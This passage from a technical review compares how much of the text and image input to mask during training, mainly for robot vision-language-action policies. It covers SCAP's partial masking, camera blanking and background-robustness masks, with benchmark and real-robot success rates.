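The table sets the fractions for text and images side by side. For supervised training, it uses the results from the earlier sections.

| Objective | Text | Images | Basis for the fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked pretraining, early defaults | 15% | 75% | Convention for text, a sweep for images |
| Masked pretraining, 2025–2026 | 5% to 50% | 70% to 75% | Sweeps, or values taken from earlier work |
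| Supervised, with a second pass on a masked copy | 15% | 50% | BERT's value for text, a nearly flat sweep for images |
| Supervised, plain masking | Often 10% | None, or about 25% | Sweeps on ordinary accuracy or unfamiliar text |
| MiMu | 20% | 10% | Sweeps on shifted test sets |

Masked pretraining nearly always hides a larger fraction of an image than of a text, and redundancy explains this well. It also explains why the masked fraction rises from text to photographs, video and then hyperspectral images, and why masking large blocks works better than masking scattered patches. Images are masked much more heavily in pretraining than in supervised training because the hidden content has to be hard to predict, whereas a supervised model needs to see enough of the image to identify the object.

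Images are more redundant than text, so they should also tolerate heavier masking in supervised training, where a network can often recognise a dog from half of its patches. Heo and colleagues mask 50% for images and 15% for text, which seems consistent with this, but neither number is a measured optimum.

MiMu's results instead suggest masking text more heavily than images, and the size of the shortcut doesn't explain this. Larger shortcuts need heavier masks, and watermarks and backgrounds usually cover many patches, so shortcut size also predicts heavier masking for images.

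The more likely explanation is that MiMu's fractions don't measure how much of the input is hidden from the model. The paper leaves unclear whether its mask hides anything. If it doesn't, the redundancy of the input and the size of the shortcut should not affect the best fraction in the usual way. The reversal is also smaller than it looks in percentages, because the best fractions come to about 26 text positions and 20 image positions, and the image optimum was less reliable.

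Another reason to mask text lightly in supervised training is that a single token, such as "not", can decide the label. If the mask hides that token, the label is wrong for the text the model sees. Masking the same fraction of a photograph at random rarely hides every patch that identifies the object. Running the method of Heo and colleagues on text and images at several masking fractions would show how much this difference matters, because the method applies the same loss to both.

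## Masking image and text together in robot training

A robot that follows instructions uses a policy, a model that chooses its movements from camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually build the policy from a pretrained vision-language model, which processes both inputs, and a smaller network called the action expert, which turns the larger model's features into movements. They train the policy on demonstrations in which a person steers the robot.

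### When the scene gives away the task

In many sets of demonstrations, the scene predicts the instruction. People tend to record one task many times in one setting, so a cabinet in view nearly always means "open the cabinet". *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a policy does without the instruction by training one on images alone. On 24 simulated household tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for a policy that also read the instruction. On LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, it succeeded between 86% and 99.6% of the time on the three groups of tasks in which each scene goes with a single task. On the fourth group, in which one scene goes with several tasks, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, against 97.4% with the instruction.

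Lian and colleagues explain this with an inequality from information theory:

I(instruction; action | image) ≤ H(instruction | image)

Once the image is known, the instruction and the action can share no more information than the uncertainty that remains about the instruction. If the scene determines the instruction, that uncertainty is zero, and a policy gains nothing on the training data by using the instruction.

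A policy trained on both images and text can follow the image rather than the instruction. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on short movements such as up or down, then kept the instruction fixed and changed the image. With the matching image, 98% of movements went in the instructed direction. This fell to 63% without an image and 35% with an image from a movement in the opposite direction, compared with 50% expected from guessing. One likely cause is that a demonstration contains hundreds of different images but only one instruction. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) also reports poor instruction following on a real robot with several cameras and attributes it to chance correlations in the images.

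A model can also learn shortcuts from text. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) argues that networks rely on whichever input best predicts the training target, often the text in question answering and the image in robot data. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes robot policies in which instruction shortcuts override the visual input. Masking only the images could strengthen such shortcuts, which is a reason to mask both inputs.

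### SCAP's two stages

SCAP, the method of Lin and colleagues whose mathematical model appeared earlier, masks both image and text. In the first stage, the vision-language model, which has about 9 billion weights, stays frozen. Only the action expert, with about 900 million weights, and the layers that connect it to the robot's state and actions learn. For each example, Lin and colleagues pool all positions that hold image content or words of the instruction, pick 30% at random, and set their embeddings to zero. They keep these positions in the sequence, use no mask token, and do not rescale the other embeddings. They never mask the robot's own state, such as its joint angles.

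After 100,000 steps they stop masking, unfreeze the vision-language model and train everything for another 100,000 steps. Both stages use about 1.2 million demonstrations. They then train for a shorter period on each benchmark's own demonstrations. When the robot is running, it always receives intact inputs.

Because the pool mixes image patches and text tokens, the share of the instruction that is masked varies. A ten-token instruction has three tokens masked on average. A decisive word such as "red" is masked 30% of the time, but all ten tokens are masked in only about one in 170,000 examples.

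The mathematical model assumes that the mask sometimes hides the whole visual cue. A 30% scattered mask can hide a cue that fills one or two positions, but it leaves a whole kitchen recognisable in almost every example, so it is uncertain whether SCAP works as the model describes.

### The sweep from 0 to 100%

Lin and colleagues repeated the procedure with first-stage masked fractions from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, keeping the data, the number of training steps and the tests the same. They tested on RoboTwin 2.0, which has 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, and RoboCasa-GR1, which has 24 simulated tabletop tasks for a humanoid. Success was highest with 20% masked on RoboTwin and 30% masked on RoboCasa-GR1. Fractions from 20% to 40% gave similar results, and higher fractions generally did worse, though success rose again at some of them. They adopted 30% because it had the best average.

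The run with 0% masking used intact inputs in both training stages, so it had the same amount of training as the masked runs. It did worse than SCAP, which means the extra training alone can't explain SCAP's results.

The 30% masking fraction was chosen on the same benchmarks that supply the headline results, so those results are slightly optimistic. Task success was nearly flat from 20% to 40%, which limits this bias. A more serious limitation is that the sweep measured ordinary task success, not how closely the policy followed the instruction, so a different fraction could be best for removing the shortcut.

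### Hiding one whole input type

The table compares SCAP with other first stages. In every row, training then continues on intact inputs. The figures are success rates in percent.

| First stage | RoboTwin | RoboCasa-GR1 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, intact inputs only | 42.1 | 47.0 | 51.7 |
| Instruction only | 42.8 | 46.6 | 45.0 |
| Images only | 50.2 | 47.4 | 63.3 |
| Whole input types dropped (50%) | 46.3 | 48.9 | 58.3 |
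| SCAP, 30% of positions | 56.5 | 58.6 | 76.7 |

The model in the row without a first stage apparently had less total training than the others, so the 0% run in the sweep is a fairer control. The comparison with the three middle rows doesn't have this problem. SCAP also beat training on intact inputs in three other network designs and with smaller models. With a vision-language model of 2 billion weights, it raised the success rate from 34.9% to 44.5% on RoboTwin and from 36.7% to 47.5% on RoboCasa-GR1.

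Hiding all of the text or all of the image gives the policy no practice at connecting words with objects, which in the mathematical model can permanently shut the pathway that combines them. When the whole instruction is hidden, the scene is the only evidence left, so training rewards the shortcut that developers want to remove. Masking scattered tokens and patches almost never hides the whole instruction.

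Training on the instruction alone is also difficult because an instruction such as "Put the bowl on the stove" does not specify where the bowl is or which movement the robot should make at a given moment. Lin, Du and colleagues, who proposed this kind of pretraining, addressed this by cutting demonstrations into 33,000 short segments and giving each a movement-level instruction, such as lowering an object towards a target. In their tests, mixing these segments with ordinary demonstrations raised success on a real robot by 45 points over no pretraining. Lin and colleagues used the same data at each stage for all the methods they compared, so their instruction-only stage probably lacked such segments.

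Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *APT* that the action expert can safely learn to move from images before it is given any text, because every image comes with its own action, which makes image-action pairs balanced. Their approach builds on the staged method of *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025). In their simulated pick-and-place test, the image-first stage raised success with unfamiliar objects from 56% to 84%, and from 34% to 58% when the surroundings were also unfamiliar.

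Xu and colleagues also add the words through new layers, because inserting them into the existing layers gave worse results. SCAP's comparison may not include those new layers, so it shows that partial masking beat simple versions of the staged methods on one network. The best version of each staged method might come closer to partial masking's performance.

### A new instruction in the same scene

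The most direct test of the shortcut is to change the instruction while keeping the scene the same. Lin and colleagues did this with four pick-and-place tasks from RoboCasa-GR1, with 100 scenes each, by changing the object or destination named in the instruction. A policy that relies only on the scene will still pursue the original goal. The table gives the percentage of attempts that achieved each goal.

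| First stage | Original instruction | Edited: old goal | Edited: new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, intact inputs only | 54.0 | 32.1 | 27.3 |
| Instruction only | 54.9 | 22.8 | 35.3 |
| Images only | 57.2 | 35.2 | 31.1 |
| Whole input types dropped (50%) | 59.3 | 23.1 | 38.9 |
| SCAP, 30% of positions | 67.2 | 12.2 | 56.5 |

After ordinary training, the robot completed the old task more often (32.1%) than the one in the edited instruction (27.3%). With SCAP, it completed the old task 12.2% of the time and the new one 56.5% of the time.

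Part of that rise reflects better motor skill, since SCAP also did better on the original instructions. To account for this, each policy's success at the new goal can be divided by its own success at the original goal. The result was about half after ordinary training and 84% with SCAP. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning lowered SCAP's score by only 1.4 points, so the policy was not simply reacting to any change in the text.

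The other rows rank differently here than on the full benchmarks. The images-only stage raised success on RoboTwin by 8 points but did not reduce how often the robot pursued the old goal. That rate was 35.2%, compared with 32.1% for ordinary training, a difference that could be due to chance. The instruction-only stage barely changed ordinary success but cut pursuit of the old goal by 9 points. Judged by task success alone, the images-only stage would look better, even though it left the shortcut in place.

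*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) aims to make the scene less useful as a substitute for the words without removing anything from the image. It adds a loss that disturbs the visual features from which a network could predict the task. This method has not been tested against SCAP, so it is unclear which reduces the shortcut more.

### Trials on a real robot

Lin and colleagues also trained a one-armed robot on three tasks with wooden blocks, each with two possible instructions. The robot had to put a roof on either the red base or the plain wooden one, choose between a triangular and a rounded roof, or build two houses whose roofs either matched the bodies in colour or did not. The team recorded 50 demonstrations per instruction and tested each method on ten new layouts per task under both instructions, for a total of 20 episodes per task and 60 per method.

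Each layout appeared with both instructions, so a policy that ignored the words would succeed in at most half of the episodes on average. Training on intact inputs gave 31 successes out of 60 (51.7%) and SCAP gave 46 (76.7%), a difference of about three times its sampling error. The images-only stage gave 38, eight fewer than SCAP, which could be due to chance.

The colour-matching task depends most on combining words with the scene. When the instruction specified mismatched colours, SCAP succeeded in seven of ten attempts, compared with four for the images-only stage and three for the instruction-only stage. When it specified matching colours, the images-only stage had one more success than SCAP. These results are consistent with the idea that hiding a whole input type damages the link between words and objects, but ten attempts are too few to establish it.

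### Hiding whole cameras

Other robot researchers have masked larger units than single positions. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MaskVLA*, worked with a two-armed robot that has a main camera overhead and one on each wrist. Their policy relied too much on the main camera, so they blanked its entire picture at random moments in training. On four RoboTwin tasks in randomised scenes, average success changed with the probability of blanking as follows:

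| Main camera blanked | Average success |
|---|---|
| Never | 55.0% |
| 5% of the time | 69.5% |
| 10% | 74.0% |
| 20% | 50.0% |

Masking single patches of the main picture with a probability of 10% gave a success rate of only 59.5%. Most of the gain from blanking came from one task, stacking three bowls, where a blanking probability of 10% raised success from 6% to 64%. The best setting varied among the other tasks, so the sharp peak may not hold for other robots.

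Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bimanual Vision-Language-Action Models via Embarrassingly Simple Modality Masking*, reached the opposite conclusion about which camera to hide. They always kept the main camera visible and sometimes hid both wrist cameras together. They also sometimes hid the whole instruction, and some of the action queries, which are learned positions that gather the information for each movement. On three RoboTwin tasks, the full method reached 64.0%, against 23.7% without masking. Hiding the main camera instead of the wrist cameras gave 37.0%, dropping tokens at random gave 31.8%, and dropping whole input types at random gave 24.1%.

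Their sweep varied the masking ratio only for the action queries. Success was 64.0% with 10% hidden, between 54% and 57% with 30% to 70% hidden, and 43.7% with 90% hidden. The queries contain no part of the picture or the instruction, so these results are a poor guide to how much of the input to hide.

The two camera results can both be right if the policies depended too heavily on different views. Jiang and colleagues started from a model pretrained with a single camera, which would make it favour the main view. Cheng and colleagues found that their policy attended to distracting objects, and they suspect the idle arm's wrist camera is the cause.

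In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) mask the input type (images, instruction or the robot's motor currents) that currently receives the most attention from the network, setting all of it to zero in some training examples. The probability of doing this rises to 60% and returns to zero before training ends, so the policy finishes training on intact inputs, as in SCAP.

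With all inputs available, a real two-armed robot succeeded in 15 of 30 trials when training hid a targeted input type, 14 with ordinary training, and 4 when the hidden type was random. When the cameras cut out for a random 10% of the policy's predictions, ordinary training fell to 2 successes and the targeted method stayed at 15. The random control also lacked a loss term that evens out attention, so either difference could explain its poor result. In these trials, targeted hiding of a whole input type helped the robot cope with losing that input but brought no clear gain when nothing was missing.

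### Hiding parts of the camera picture

Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models*, tested different mask shapes as a way to reduce another weakness of robot policies, dependence on a familiar background. They trained on 50 RoboTwin tasks with one fixed background and tested with new table and wall textures. They left half of the training examples intact, and in the other half they drew the masked fraction at random between 0 and 100%. The table gives success rates in percent.

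| What they hid | Familiar background | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9 | 7.6 |
| A random rectangle, one camera | 78.4 | 27.4 |
| Random patches, one camera | 79.4 | 30.1 |
| Object-like shapes, one camera | 79.2 | 53.4 |
| Object-like shapes, same total spread over three cameras | 80.9 | 41.2 |
| Object-like shapes, full strength in all three cameras | 80.2 | 58.1 |

These masks are light on average. Hiding part of one camera's picture removes about 8% of all image content in training, and masking all three cameras at full strength removes 25%. The shape and concentration of the mask mattered more than the average amount removed. With the same 8% removed, success was 12 points higher when the mask covered a lot of one picture than when it covered a little of each.

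These masks fill the hidden area with random colours or textures, so some of the gain could come from training on scenes that vary more than the fixed background. In a separate comparison with lighter masks, Ding and colleagues blocked attention to image positions inside the network, which adds no new colours. Success on new backgrounds rose from 7.6% to 17.0% with this method, and to 20.6% with painting over squares of matching size in the picture. Hiding alone therefore helps, but this comparison did not include the object-like shapes that worked best.

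Two other papers used scattered masks without comparing fractions in this way. *FOCI Policy* (2026) drops a random share of the tokens that describe a robot's surroundings in 3D. Without the masking, success fell on most of five simulated tasks and rose slightly on one. Outside robotics, *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) blacks out random squares 14 pixels wide to make corrupted images for an extra training loss, because noise in single pixels left the content recognisable.

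Ding and colleagues then ran 1,500 trials on a real two-armed robot, half after ordinary training and half after training with object-like masks in all camera views. Success in the familiar setting rose from 80.7% to 86.0%. On a blue tabletop it rose from 0.7% to 78.0%, and in dim light from 10.0% to 72.7%. With unfamiliar objects on the table, it rose only from 49.3% to 56.0%. The instructions stayed intact and the tests did not swap them, so these trials measure reliance on the background and don't show whether the robot followed the instructions any better.
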